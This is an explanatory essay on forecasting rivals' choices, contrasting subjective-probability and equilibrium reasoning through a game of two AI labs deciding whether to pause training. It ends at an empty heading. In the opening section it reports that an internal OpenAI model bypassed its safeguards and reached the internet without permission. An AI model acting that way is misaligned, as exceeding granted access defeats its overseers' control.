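# Subjective probabilities and equilibrium reasoning in predicting other actors' choices

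## Two ways to put a probability on someone else's choice

Someone who must act before knowing what another actor will do needs to forecast that actor's choice. One way is to treat the choice like any other uncertain event, such as rain tomorrow, and assign it a probability after weighing the evidence. Another is to consider what the actor wants and what it expects everyone else to do, and then work out which action follows. Decision analysts have mostly defended the first method, and game theorists the second. The two methods can give different probabilities for the same choice, which matters to anyone forecasting what an AI company or a government will do.

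AI companies now face the question of whether a rival will pause a risky training run. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large dataset. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. How could a forecaster at a competing lab have estimated, in early October, the probability that Anthropic would pause?

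She could have judged it directly, beginning with the track record. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In Metaculus' *labs pausing large training runs* (2024), 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance. By November 2025, weeks before the deadline, the figure listed beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was 0.1%. This record makes a pause look very unlikely.

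*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. A day later, on 12 September, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as a probability, gave much higher probabilities than Metaculus had. A market shown on Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* stood at 13% in June 2026. On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training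 this month* (2026).

These figures come from different questions, so they don't form one series. Metaculus asked about an announcement covering every large run, while the 13% market would pay out if any of four companies paused "any AI research training or development" for safety. Anthropic's case shows how much such wording matters. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a decision to delay pre-training by more than a month. The delay itself began in November, so how good the 40% looks depends on whether an October decision to postpone a November run counts as a pause in October.

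The forecaster could instead have started from Anthropic's side and asked what it would lose by pausing. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has a similar worry. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, calls for shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The derivation gets hard here because what a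 lab wants to do depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the rival is in the same position.

### A game with two labs

In a simple model of this difficulty, two labs, A and B, each choose Pause or Continue without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs represent everything a lab cares about, including safety and profit.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
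| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both labs pause, both have time to make their systems safer and neither loses ground. If both continue, they race and share the risk. A lab that continues alone gains a lead but still runs a risk, which is why it gets no more than 3. A lab that pauses alone loses ground and is still exposed to its rival's risky model. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

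Lab A has a belief about B, that is, a subjective probability *p* that B will pause. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For A:

- Pause: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Continue: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pausing has the higher expected payoff when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. An action with the highest expected payoff given a belief is a best response to that belief. So Pause is A's best response if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause, and Continue is A's best response if A thinks B is less likely than that. At exactly 2/3, both actions have an expected payoff of 8/3, so A has no reason to prefer either.

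If A adopted the 40% that traders gave in October, pausing would be worth 1.6 and continuing 2.4, so A should continue. At 80%, pausing would be worth 3.2 and continuing 2.8, so A should pause. On the decision-analytic view, a modeller may hold any coherent beliefs about others' choices (those that obey the rules of probability) and should act on them.

If lab A believes there is a 40% chance that B will pause, A continues. Suppose B is rational, knows the payoffs and can work out what A believes. B then expects A to continue, and B's best response is to continue too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. The probability that B pauses is therefore 0, not 40%. On the equilibrium view, beliefs about rational actors must be consistent with those actors' own reasoning and beliefs, and A's 40% estimate is not. The obvious objection is that A may have no grounds for thinking that B can work out its beliefs.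 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued over this with the game theorist John Harsanyi in 1982, and the question of method is still debated.

 More exactly, it has outlasted their exchange: nothing here says how much one lab can know of another's beliefs.

### Three equilibria, then one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each actor, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Both labs pausing is an equilibrium because neither would give up a payoff of 4 for the 3 it would get by continuing alone. Both labs continuing is another, because a lab that paused alone would drop from 2 to 0. These are pure equilibria, in which each lab takes one action for certain.

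The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each lab pauses with probability 2/3. At that probability the other lab is indifferent between pausing and not pausing, so it may as well randomise in the same proportion. Few people expect a company's board to choose at random, and many game theorists read the 2/3 as each lab's belief about the other. If the labs did randomise independently, exactly one would pause in four cases out of nine.

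In equilibrium, then, the rival pauses with probability 0, 2/3 or 1. Requiring consistency rules out 40%, but it leaves a forecaster with three very different probabilities.

Both labs like mutual pausing best, which is a reason to choose 1, but pausing is riskier. Continue always yields at least 2, while Pause can yield 0, and a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or continue expects 2.5 from continuing and only 2 from pausing. Even a lab that intends to continue gains if its rival pauses (3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to announce a pause whatever it plans to do. This makes public endorsements of a slower pace weaker evidence, but they still have some value because breaking a public promise can harm a lab in ways that the table leaves out.

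The lone continuer's payoff might instead be 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the lead is worth more than the labs thought. With the other payoffs unchanged, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing if B pauses, and 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing if B continues. B faces the same payoffs, so continuing is now a dominant action for both labs, meaning it is better whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to continue, although both would prefer the outcome in which both pause. A forecaster who knows B's payoffs and knows that B is rational can put the probability that B pauses at 0, without knowing what B thinks of A.

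Deriving a prediction can require many assumptions about what the actors know. Suppose B's payoff for continuing alone is 5, while A's is still 3. B then continues. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do, so to predict that A will also continue, the forecaster must assume that A is rational, knows B's payoffs and knows that B is rational. Longer chains of reasoning require more assumptions of this kind. Game theorists often make them all at once by assuming common knowledge, which means that all actors know something, all know that all know it, and so on without end. In the original game, even common knowledge of the payoffs and of both labs' rationality isn't enough to predict what either lab will do. Each lab does best to pause if it expects the other to pause and to continue if it expects the other to continue, and either expectation could be right.

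So it matters a great deal whether 3 or 5 is closer to the truth. We can't tell from the labs' public statements, because caution puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage in both versions of the game.

### What the forecast is for

What a rational lab should believe, what real labs will do, and how their choices would change under a new policy are separate questions, and an answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

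The question of rational belief is whether A's belief need only be coherent or must also fit B's reasoning about A. This is a question about standards, so we can't answer it from records of how labs behaved, just as we can't work out seven times eight by surveying people's arithmetic mistakes.

Real labs may fall short of either standard. Their leaders may disagree, misjudge the payoffs, or think only a step or two ahead, as in experimenters' level-k models. A lab's choice also doesn't reveal its belief. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic may have thought it likely that others would slow down too. Or it may not have expected its payoff to fall anywhere near 0. Tech Trenches reports that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. Its delay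 was also less than a full Pause, since smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's longer record is also hard to interpret. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

Forecasts of real conduct can at least be scored. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the lab pauses and 0.16 if it doesn't. The mixed equilibrium's forecast of 2/3 scores about 0.11 if the lab pauses and 0.44 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0 scores 1 if the lab pauses and 0 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.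 One event is weak evidence about a method, so comparing methods requires many events. It also requires a single probability for each event, so an answer of "0, 2/3 or 1" can't be scored.

Forecasting ordinary questions well may not mean forecasting policy questions well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates ordinary questions (will this happen?) from conditional ones (if that happens, how likely is this?) and causal ones (would that bring this about?). For example, labs might usually pause in years when Congress passes a law on pausing, but only because Congress passes such laws when the labs are ready to pause anyway. In that case, the law has little effect.

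Here a model of incentives has an advantage over the track record, because it can represent a rule that nobody has tried. Suppose a government fines every lab that continues in the game with the payoff of 5. A fine of 1.5 cuts the payoff to 3.5 for continuing alone and 0.5 for racing together. Continue is no longer dominant, and a lab should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. But both labs continuing is still an equilibrium, so the fine makes a pause possible, not certain. A fine of 2.5 cuts the payoffs to 2.5 for continuing alone and −0.5 for racing together, which makes Pause dominant. These results assume that the payoffs are right and that the labs respond to them, which is again a question about how labs actually behave.

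A lab can also try to change its rival's choice by going first. Suppose A pauses where B can see it and can't easily reverse the decision. In the original game, B then gets 4 from pausing and 3 from continuing, so it pauses. With the higher payoff, B gets 5 from continuing, so it continues. This requires B to see the pause, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies the idea to states. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, then try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the deal fails and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless. Whether such a signal would work depends on what China's leaders think they would gain by continuing alone.

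## The dispute between Kadane and Larkey and Harsanyi

A lab that pauses first, in full view of its rival, is betting on how the rival will respond. In the original two-lab game, A wins the bet if B follows its own interest, so A has to judge how likely that is. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should put a subjective probability on each later move, including moves that look irrational, and then decide as if no other player were involved. He limited his claim to games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

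A year later Kadane and Larkey made a similar case for games in general, and Harsanyi answered them in the same issue of *Management Science*. All three accepted subjective probabilities but disagreed about whether knowing that a rival is rational, and expects you to be rational, determines what you should believe about its choice.

### Betting on a sensible stranger

In Rosenthal's first example, Player 1 can take a sum of money and end the game, or leave the outcome to Player 2. Player 2 then chooses between nothing for either of them and a split that gives Player 1 a million dollars and Player 2 one dollar. Player 2 gains a dollar from the split, so if Player 1 is certain that Player 2 will choose it, Player 1 should turn down any sum below a million. Rosenthal asked people what sum would make them indifferent between taking it and leaving the outcome to Player 2. They named less than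 a million, even when he told them that Player 2 was a very sensible person who would stay anonymous.

He concluded that when the stakes are high, people don't fully rely on others to act in their own interest. His poll was informal, and it recorded how people say they would bet without establishing how they should. But their doubt is understandable. Someone who cares only about the average number of dollars should turn down $950,000 only if they are more than 95% sure that a stranger will act in the stranger's own interest. The stranger might make a mistake, or might not think carefully when only a dollar is at stake. Rosenthal adds that other players may simplify a situation too uncertain to model in full, or may have a different idea of what is rational.

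In a longer game, small doubts like these can change a prediction completely. Rosenthal describes a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or go on. Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which means working out the best last move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start. Here the last player does better by stopping, so the player before should stop first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. In every Nash equilibrium, Player 1 stops at once.

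Rosenthal then supposed that a player picks the better of two actions with a probability of 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in expected payoff between them:

- At the last move, Player 2 gains 1 by stopping, so the probability of going on is 0.1.
- One move earlier, Player 1 gets 8 by stopping and 7.3 on average by going on, so the probability of going on is 0.22.
- One move before that, Player 2 gets 9 by stopping and about 8.66 by going on, so the probability of going on is about 0.36.

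The probability of going on keeps rising and reaches 1 before the calculation gets back to the first move. So the players start by going on, whereas in equilibrium they would stop immediately. Rosenthal admitted that the exact formula was hard to believe. He thought the same result would hold for many other formulas, provided that the probabilities depend strongly enough on the payoffs and that all players know this about one another. The second condition is a form of common knowledge, so his example still relies on some of game theory's demanding assumptions.

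He applied the idea to a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town, one after another, a single rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A rival that stays out gets 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If the rival enters, the chain can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. In the last town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it cooperates, and the rival enters. A price war in town 19 therefore can't deter anyone, and the same reasoning applies back to town 1. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain gets 40 in total instead of the 100 it would get if they all stayed out. Selten found this hard to believe because, intuitively, a few early price wars would scare off most of the remaining rivals.

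Rosenthal argued that intuition is right. The rival in town 20 can't be certain that the chain will cooperate, and it should stay out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In his view, such doubts build up from town to town, as they do in the turn-taking game, until a large share of the rivals stay out.

Rosenthal omits the details, and a step seems to be missing. If the last rival's belief depends only on the payoffs still to come, a price war in town 19 does not change that belief, and the chain loses the full 2. The argument works better if rivals also learn from the price wars they have seen. The chain gets 5 instead of 2 when a rival stays out, a gain of 3. With one town left, a price war is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of entry there by more than two-thirds. With ten towns left, it only needs to cut the chance of entry in each by more than one-fifteenth.

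The two-lab game is too short for doubts to build up in this way. Suppose Rosenthal's formula applies to its payoffs and A moves first. In the original game, B follows a pause with probability 0.9, so A expects 3.6 from pausing and 2 from continuing, and should pause. If a lab that continues alone gets 5 instead, B follows a pause with probability 0.1, so A expects only 0.4 from pausing and should continue. Backward induction leads to the same choice for A as Rosenthal's formula in each version. A series of decisions about successive training runs would be more like the chain store's problem, since each lab could learn from the other's earlier choices.

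### Any coherent belief will do

Rosenthal thought his reasoning might apply, to some extent, to games in which players move without seeing each other's choices. Kadane and Larkey did not limit their reasoning in this way. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), they argued that a player needs a belief about what the others will do and should choose whatever has the highest expected utility given that belief, where utility is a number for how much the player values an outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended the same position in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982). He held that other people are as much a part of the outside world as anything else, though a complicated part. Their possible actions are therefore possible states of the world, and a player who has assigned probabilities to them need only maximise expected utility.

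A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. According to the summary of Kadane and Larkey's argument in Levi's *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), no standard of Bayesian rationality determines which probabilities a player should assign to the other players' choices. Whether the others are rational, and whether they think the player is, are empirical questions, just like what they want and what they know. A player should use all the evidence about how the others behave, but players who do so are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

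Suppose, in the original two-lab game, A thinks B is 40% likely to pause, while B thinks A is 80% likely to pause. A continues and B pauses, so A gets 3 and B gets 0. This isn't an equilibrium, because B would have done better to continue. But each lab made the best choice given its own forecast. B's forecast was bad, but that doesn't make B irrational by Kadane and Larkey's standard.

If Kadane and Larkey are right, game theorists' solution concepts lose their special authority. A solution concept is a rule, such as Nash equilibrium, for picking out the outcomes that a theory accepts. Kadane and Larkey also thought that some of the field's main distinctions would matter much less. One is the distinction between games with two players and games with more, since a third lab would only give A more combinations of choices to put probabilities on. Another is the distinction between zero-sum games,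 in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and other games. In one zero-sum game, for example, one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. In equilibrium both choose at random, but a matcher who thinks the opponent is 60% likely to choose heads should choose heads.

Whether a game is played once or repeatedly would matter more than game theorists had assumed, probably in part because repeated play produces evidence about the other player. A player's move may also change what the other expects in later rounds, so it is no longer a bet on an event the player can't influence.

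Their critics mainly complain that this leaves the hardest part undone. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (2017), Kadane and Larkey did want researchers to study where players' beliefs come from, and suggested turning to cognitive psychology. Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley, whom Larrouy and Lecouteux quote, object that in many games the right choice follows trivially once someone has supplied the beliefs. In the two-lab game, for example, once A is given *p*, A only has to check whether it is above 2/3, so almost all the difficulty lies in finding *p*.

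### What Harsanyi thought they had thrown away

Harsanyi accepted subjective probability and had himself brought it into game theory in the late 1960s, to analyze games whose players don't know each other's payoffs. His objection, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), was that Kadane and Larkey ignored the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He saw game theory as the study of what acting rationally means in that situation. Larrouy and Lecouteux quote him as saying that the task is to find out how to choose the probabilities "in a rational manner".

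The information matters a great deal if the lone continuer gets 5, because it then lowers the probability of a pause to 0. A forecaster who stays at 40% because prediction markets gave that figure is then ignoring something she knows, so Harsanyi's criticism is fair.

In the original game, the same information constrains the forecast much less, because a rational B may pause or not. The forecaster's 40% could be her estimate of the chance that B is confident enough in A to pause. That estimate is consistent with B being rational and thinking that A is rational too. Only the further assumption that B can work out what A believes would rule it out.

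A Bayesian forecaster can also use evidence that B thinks carefully about its rivals, by revising her probability. Kadane and Larkey deny that this revision must end at an equilibrium. The two sides therefore differ less over whether to use the information than over how much follows from it, and in the original game Kadane and Larkey are right.

Harsanyi also made a weaker claim, which is much easier to accept. He wrote that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be fully rational. A forecaster can learn from the two-lab game that B's choice depends on whether its confidence in A is above or below 2/3. She can then look for evidence of what B's leaders think of A, which she might otherwise have neglected in favour of B's own record on safety. This helps even if nobody at B uses game theory. But Kadane and Larkey could agree with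 all of this, since it uses equilibrium analysis to suggest what the forecaster should investigate, without letting it overrule her conclusions.

The rest of the 1982 exchange, Kadane and Larkey's *Reply to Professor Harsanyi* and the rejoinder by Harsanyi (1982), takes up only two pages. Both sides' arguments reappeared in other work. Kadane and the statistician Morris DeGroot argued in 1983 that two Bayesians who play optimally against each other need not reach a Nash equilibrium, as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) recall in *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions*. On where a belief about an opponent comes from, Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011) answer in *Elicitation for games* that an analyst can elicit it from a person exactly as for any other uncertain event. This would establish what the person believes, but not that the belief is a good one.

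The game theorist Robert Aumann renewed Harsanyi's criticism in 1987. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux, he proposed building the players' expectation of one another's rationality into their beliefs, using a common prior (the assumption that actors' beliefs differ only because they received different information). Larrouy and Lecouteux think this is too demanding for real people. They also object that theorists who follow this approach work backwards from a choice to the beliefs that would justify it, and such beliefs can't help a player who has yet to choose.

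### Advice and forecasts

Kadane and Larkey broadened their criticism in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They argued that researchers on decision-making often confuse normative claims, about what people should do, with descriptive claims, about what people do. They blamed this partly on the difficulty of studying thought scientifically, and said that poor methods of testing models kept the confusion going.

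In the two-lab game, A wants to know what B will do. Harsanyi's theory prescribes what B should do if B is rational and expects A to be rational too. This advice predicts B's choice only if B follows it, and A would have to observe B to find out whether B does.

The game also shows why the claim that labs play equilibria is hard to test. If both labs pause or both continue, a modeller can say that they played an equilibrium, and if only one pauses, she can appeal to the mixed equilibrium. No single outcome could count against the claim. To test it, she would have to say beforehand which equilibrium she expected, or collect a large number of similar cases.

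Kadane and Larkey thought a Bayesian could avoid the confusion by admitting that information is incomplete and theories of behaviour are imperfect. A's decision then has a normative part, the rule that it should choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and a descriptive part, the estimate of *p*. A bad estimate gives A no reason to abandon the rule.

The economist Martin Shubik replied in the pages that followed with *Comment on "The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts"* (1983). The decision theorist Robert Nau's later paper *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* groups this comment with Harsanyi's as a response to Kadane and Larkey's critiques.

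*Management Science* had also published three notes on the original exchange a month earlier. In *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, Kahan (1983) called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but thought managers should pay attention to their differences. In *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Roth and Schoumaker (1983) briefly discussed some relevant empirical results.

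Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983) was the most constructive of the three and drew on the theory of competitive bidding. A firm that bids for a contract has to guess what its competitors will bid, and they may have analysed the contest carefully or badly, or be preoccupied with other matters. Rothkopf proposed models in which both rational analysis and other factors influence competitors, and described two.

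A simple version of the idea, though not one he proposed, fits the two-lab game with the higher payoff of 5. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 80% likely that B will decide by weighing the payoffs, in which case it will continue. Otherwise, she thinks, pressure from staff, investors or politicians will decide the matter, and a pause is as likely as not. Her probability that B pauses is then 10%, well below the market's 40%, because she has used the information that Harsanyi didn't want to lose. But it isn't 0, and she couldn't have derived the 80% or the even odds from the payoff table, since both are direct beliefs of the kind Kadane and Larkey defended.

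### Myerson's regress

Roger Myerson raises a more basic problem with the decision-analytic approach in his 1991 textbook *Game Theory* (quoted in lecture slides by the statistician David Banks, *Adversarial Risk Analysis*). To judge what the others will do, Myerson writes, a player may try to imagine himself in their place. He then sees that they can't choose until they have judged what he will do. So he can't predict them until he knows what an intelligent person would expect of him, which is the problem he started with. Myerson concludes that the player would have to give up the decision-analytic approach and try to solve everyone's decision problem at the same time, as game theorists do.

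Myerson (1992) uses "intelligent" to mean that a player knows at least as much about the game as the social scientists studying it. Two labs that keep their plans secret may know much less than that.

But suppose both labs are intelligent in this sense and are playing the original game. A has no idea how likely B thinks A is to pause, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. B pauses only if it thinks the probability that A pauses is above 2/3, so A puts the probability that B pauses at 1/3, and continues. A then imagines B reasoning the same way about A. B would conclude that A is only 1/3 likely to pause, and would continue. A's probability that B pauses therefore falls from 1/3 to 0, and further steps of this reasoning leave it there.

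A could also have started out more hopeful. Suppose B's public statements persuade A that there is an 80% chance that B's value is above 2/3. A then thinks B is 80% likely to pause, and pauses. If A then imagines B reasoning in the same way, B would think A is 80% likely to pause and would certainly pause. A's probability that B will pause rises from 0.8 to 1 and stays there.

Each extra step moves a starting guess below 2/3 down to 0 and a starting guess above 2/3 up to 1. This supports Myerson's point about grounding, because if B reasons just as A does, one more step of reflection overturns a belief of 40%. But A had a belief at every step, and each belief was enough to determine its decision. In this game the extra steps don't change that decision, because a lab that starts below 2/3 continues throughout and a lab that starts above 2/3 pauses throughout. The regress shows that direct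 beliefs can be badly grounded and that more reasoning of the same kind won't improve the grounds, but it doesn't show that direct beliefs are impossible.

Myerson's remedy doesn't improve them either, because solving both labs' problems simultaneously only leads back to the three equilibria. To choose among these, A needs a judgement about B that isn't in the table, such as how seriously to take B's public promises, and it needed the same kind of judgement for its starting guess.

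With the payoff of 5, continuing is dominant, so there is no regress. A regress arises only when each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that people get past the regress by simulation, using their own minds as a model of someone else's. Their main example has the same structure as the original two-lab game. The players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. One player imagines being the other and supposes that the other expects cooperation. She concludes that the other's best reply is to cooperate, so she cooperates too. But the other player may think differently. Some people choose the option with the best worst case, which in the two-lab game means continuing. Experiments have also found that people predicting others' choices tend to assume that others think as they do. Simulation does give A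 a belief about B, but that belief is reliable only to the extent that A and B think alike.

B's past conduct in similar situations, where it exists, is a better source. Those choices already reflect whatever B thought about its rivals, so A doesn't have to reconstruct the reasoning. Past conduct helps least when the situation is new, or when A's own decision will change what B expects. If A is considering the first public pause in the industry, for example, it has no past reaction from B to consult and has to ask how B would interpret the pause.

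Banks takes the regress seriously but, unlike Myerson, doesn't return to game theory. In his method, adversarial risk analysis, the analyst derives a probability for an opponent's choice from the analyst's own beliefs about the opponent's goals, beliefs and way of reasoning. The analyst can assign probabilities to different ways of reasoning, such as not thinking strategically, thinking one step ahead, or looking for an equilibrium. Each further step requires more guesses about what the opponent believes, and Banks warns that every version of the method takes considerable effort.

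## What mutual rationality implies about beliefs

An analyst forecasting lab B's choice might assume that B is rational, that B thinks A is rational, and so on. She needs to know which probabilities for that choice each assumption rules out. In the thirteen years after Harsanyi's 1982 reply, game theorists worked out much of the answer by adding assumptions about the players' beliefs one at a time and proving what followed from each.

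### Common belief in rationality

A rational player chooses a best response to some belief, so a forecaster can begin by discarding any action that is a best response to no belief at all. With two players, these are exactly the actions that some alternative beats whatever the other player does, according to Pacuit and Roy, in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. (The alternative may be a random mixture of actions.)

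She can discard more if there is common belief in rationality, which means that all players are rational, all are certain of this, all are certain that all are certain, and so on. She first deletes every action that another action beats. Since the players are certain that nobody will use those actions, she then looks at the smaller game that remains and deletes whatever is beaten there, until there is nothing left to delete. Pacuit and Roy give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

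| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

The column player always gets 0 from Right and more from Left, so we can eliminate Right. Bottom was worth considering only because it yields 4 against Right. Against Left and Centre it yields 0, while Top yields 3 or 1, so we can eliminate Bottom too. The other four actions survive because Top and Left are best responses to each other, as are Middle and Centre.

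With two players, the surviving actions are the rationalizable ones, those that are a best response to some belief compatible with common belief in everyone's rationality. Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) developed the idea independently. Pacuit and Roy also point to an early version in Spohn (1982), which is a little surprising because Spohn was defending the decision-analytic view.

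The theorem needs the endless chain of beliefs only to cover every finite game. In any particular game, a limited number of steps is enough. To delete Bottom, for example, the row player only has to know the column player's payoffs and be certain that the column player is rational.

In the two-lab game with a payoff of 5 for continuing alone, Continue is dominant, so the first round of elimination removes Pause. After that round, the only belief about B consistent with mutual rationality is that it will certainly continue.

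In the original game, rationality rules out neither Pause nor Continue, because each is a best response to some belief about the rival. A might be sure that B will pause because A thinks B is sure that A will pause, and so on without end. The same kind of chain supports Continue. If A doesn't know which chain describes B, it can put any probability on a pause, including the 40% from the prediction market. Bernheim argues that nobody can discard a rationalizable strategy on grounds of rationality alone. So in this game, common belief in rationality leaves A as free to choose its probabilities as Kadane and Larkey said it was.

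### Two rational labs, one bad outcome

Suppose A thinks B is 90% likely to pause. Pausing is then worth 3.6 to A and continuing is worth 2.9, so A pauses. B thinks A is only 30% likely to pause, which makes pausing worth 1.2 to B and continuing worth 2.3, so B continues. A gets 0 and B gets 3, and this pair of choices isn't an equilibrium.

Common belief in rationality doesn't exclude this outcome. Some labs might be hopeful and others gloomy. A hopeful lab is certain that its rival is hopeful, so it pauses, while a gloomy lab is certain that its rival is gloomy, so it continues. Both kinds are rational. A could reach its 90% by giving B a 90% chance of being hopeful and a 10% chance of being gloomy, and B could reach its 30% by giving A a 30% chance of being hopeful and a 70% chance of being gloomy. A is wrong about B, but each lab believes that the other is rational, believes that the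 other believes this, and so on.

Brandenburger and Dekel note in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* that some critics fault Nash equilibrium for admitting implausible outcomes and others for excluding perfectly rational behaviour. Both criticisms apply to the two-lab game. It has three equilibria, which is too many for a forecaster, and none of them allows for the behaviour of these two labs.

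### Adding a common prior

The mismatch can occur even if the labs have a common prior and differ only in their information.

Suppose executives from the two labs meet privately, and each side forms a good or a bad impression. In 40 such meetings, both impressions would be good 27 times, both bad 7 times, only A's good 3 times, and only B's good 3 times. Both labs know these frequencies, but each knows only its own impression. Each lab pauses after a good impression and continues after a bad one.

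If A's impression is good, B's is also good in 27 cases out of 30, so A thinks B is 90% likely to pause, and A pauses. If B's impression is bad, A's is good in 3 cases out of 10, so B thinks A is 30% likely to pause, and B continues. These are the same mismatched beliefs as before, but now they come from a single prior. A pauses alone in 3 cases out of 40.

This pattern is a correlated equilibrium. Imagine that chance draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the suggestion while the others follow theirs. For A, the condition is

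Σₖ [*h*(*j*, *k*) − *h*(*q*, *k*)] · *p*(*j*, *k*) ≥ 0

for every suggested action *j* and every alternative *q*. Here *p*(*j*, *k*) is the probability that chance suggests *j* to A and *k* to B, *h* is A's payoff, and the sum runs over B's actions. B has a matching condition. With the 40 meetings:

- If chance suggests Pause to A, the sum is (4 − 3) × 27/40 + (0 − 2) × 3/40 = 21/40.
- If chance suggests Continue to A, it is (3 − 4) × 3/40 + (2 − 0) × 7/40 = 11/40.

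Both are positive, and the same sums apply to B, so neither lab can gain by disobeying.

A correlated equilibrium can arise without anyone suggesting actions to the players. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes the world as a set of possible states, each of which specifies everything the players might be uncertain about, including what each of them does. The players share a prior over the states, and each learns something about which state is true. If every player chooses a best response to their information in every state, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium. This is because a player whose action is always best given their information can't gain by switching to another action whenever they would have played the first. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

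Aumann thought this reconciled the Bayesian and game-theoretic views. Bayesians who accept a common prior also arrive at an equilibrium, though a different kind from Nash's.

In the game with the payoff of 5, both labs still continue for certain. In the original game, the inequalities require mutual pausing to be at least twice as likely as a pause by A alone, and mutual continuing to be at least half as likely as a pause by A alone. The same holds for a pause by B alone. If each kind of lone pause has probability *x*, the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to at least 4.5*x*, so *x* is at most 2/9. The chance that exactly one lab pauses is therefore at most 4/9, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. Without a common prior, the labs could misjudge each other every time.

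The common prior therefore helps a forecaster estimate how often the labs will make different choices, but not the probability that B pauses. Both labs might base their choices on a public event, such as a regulator's announcement, pausing together after one outcome and continuing together after the other. That is a correlated equilibrium whatever the probability of each outcome, so the forecaster's 40% is consistent with a common prior, as is any other probability.

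### Whose probabilities are they?

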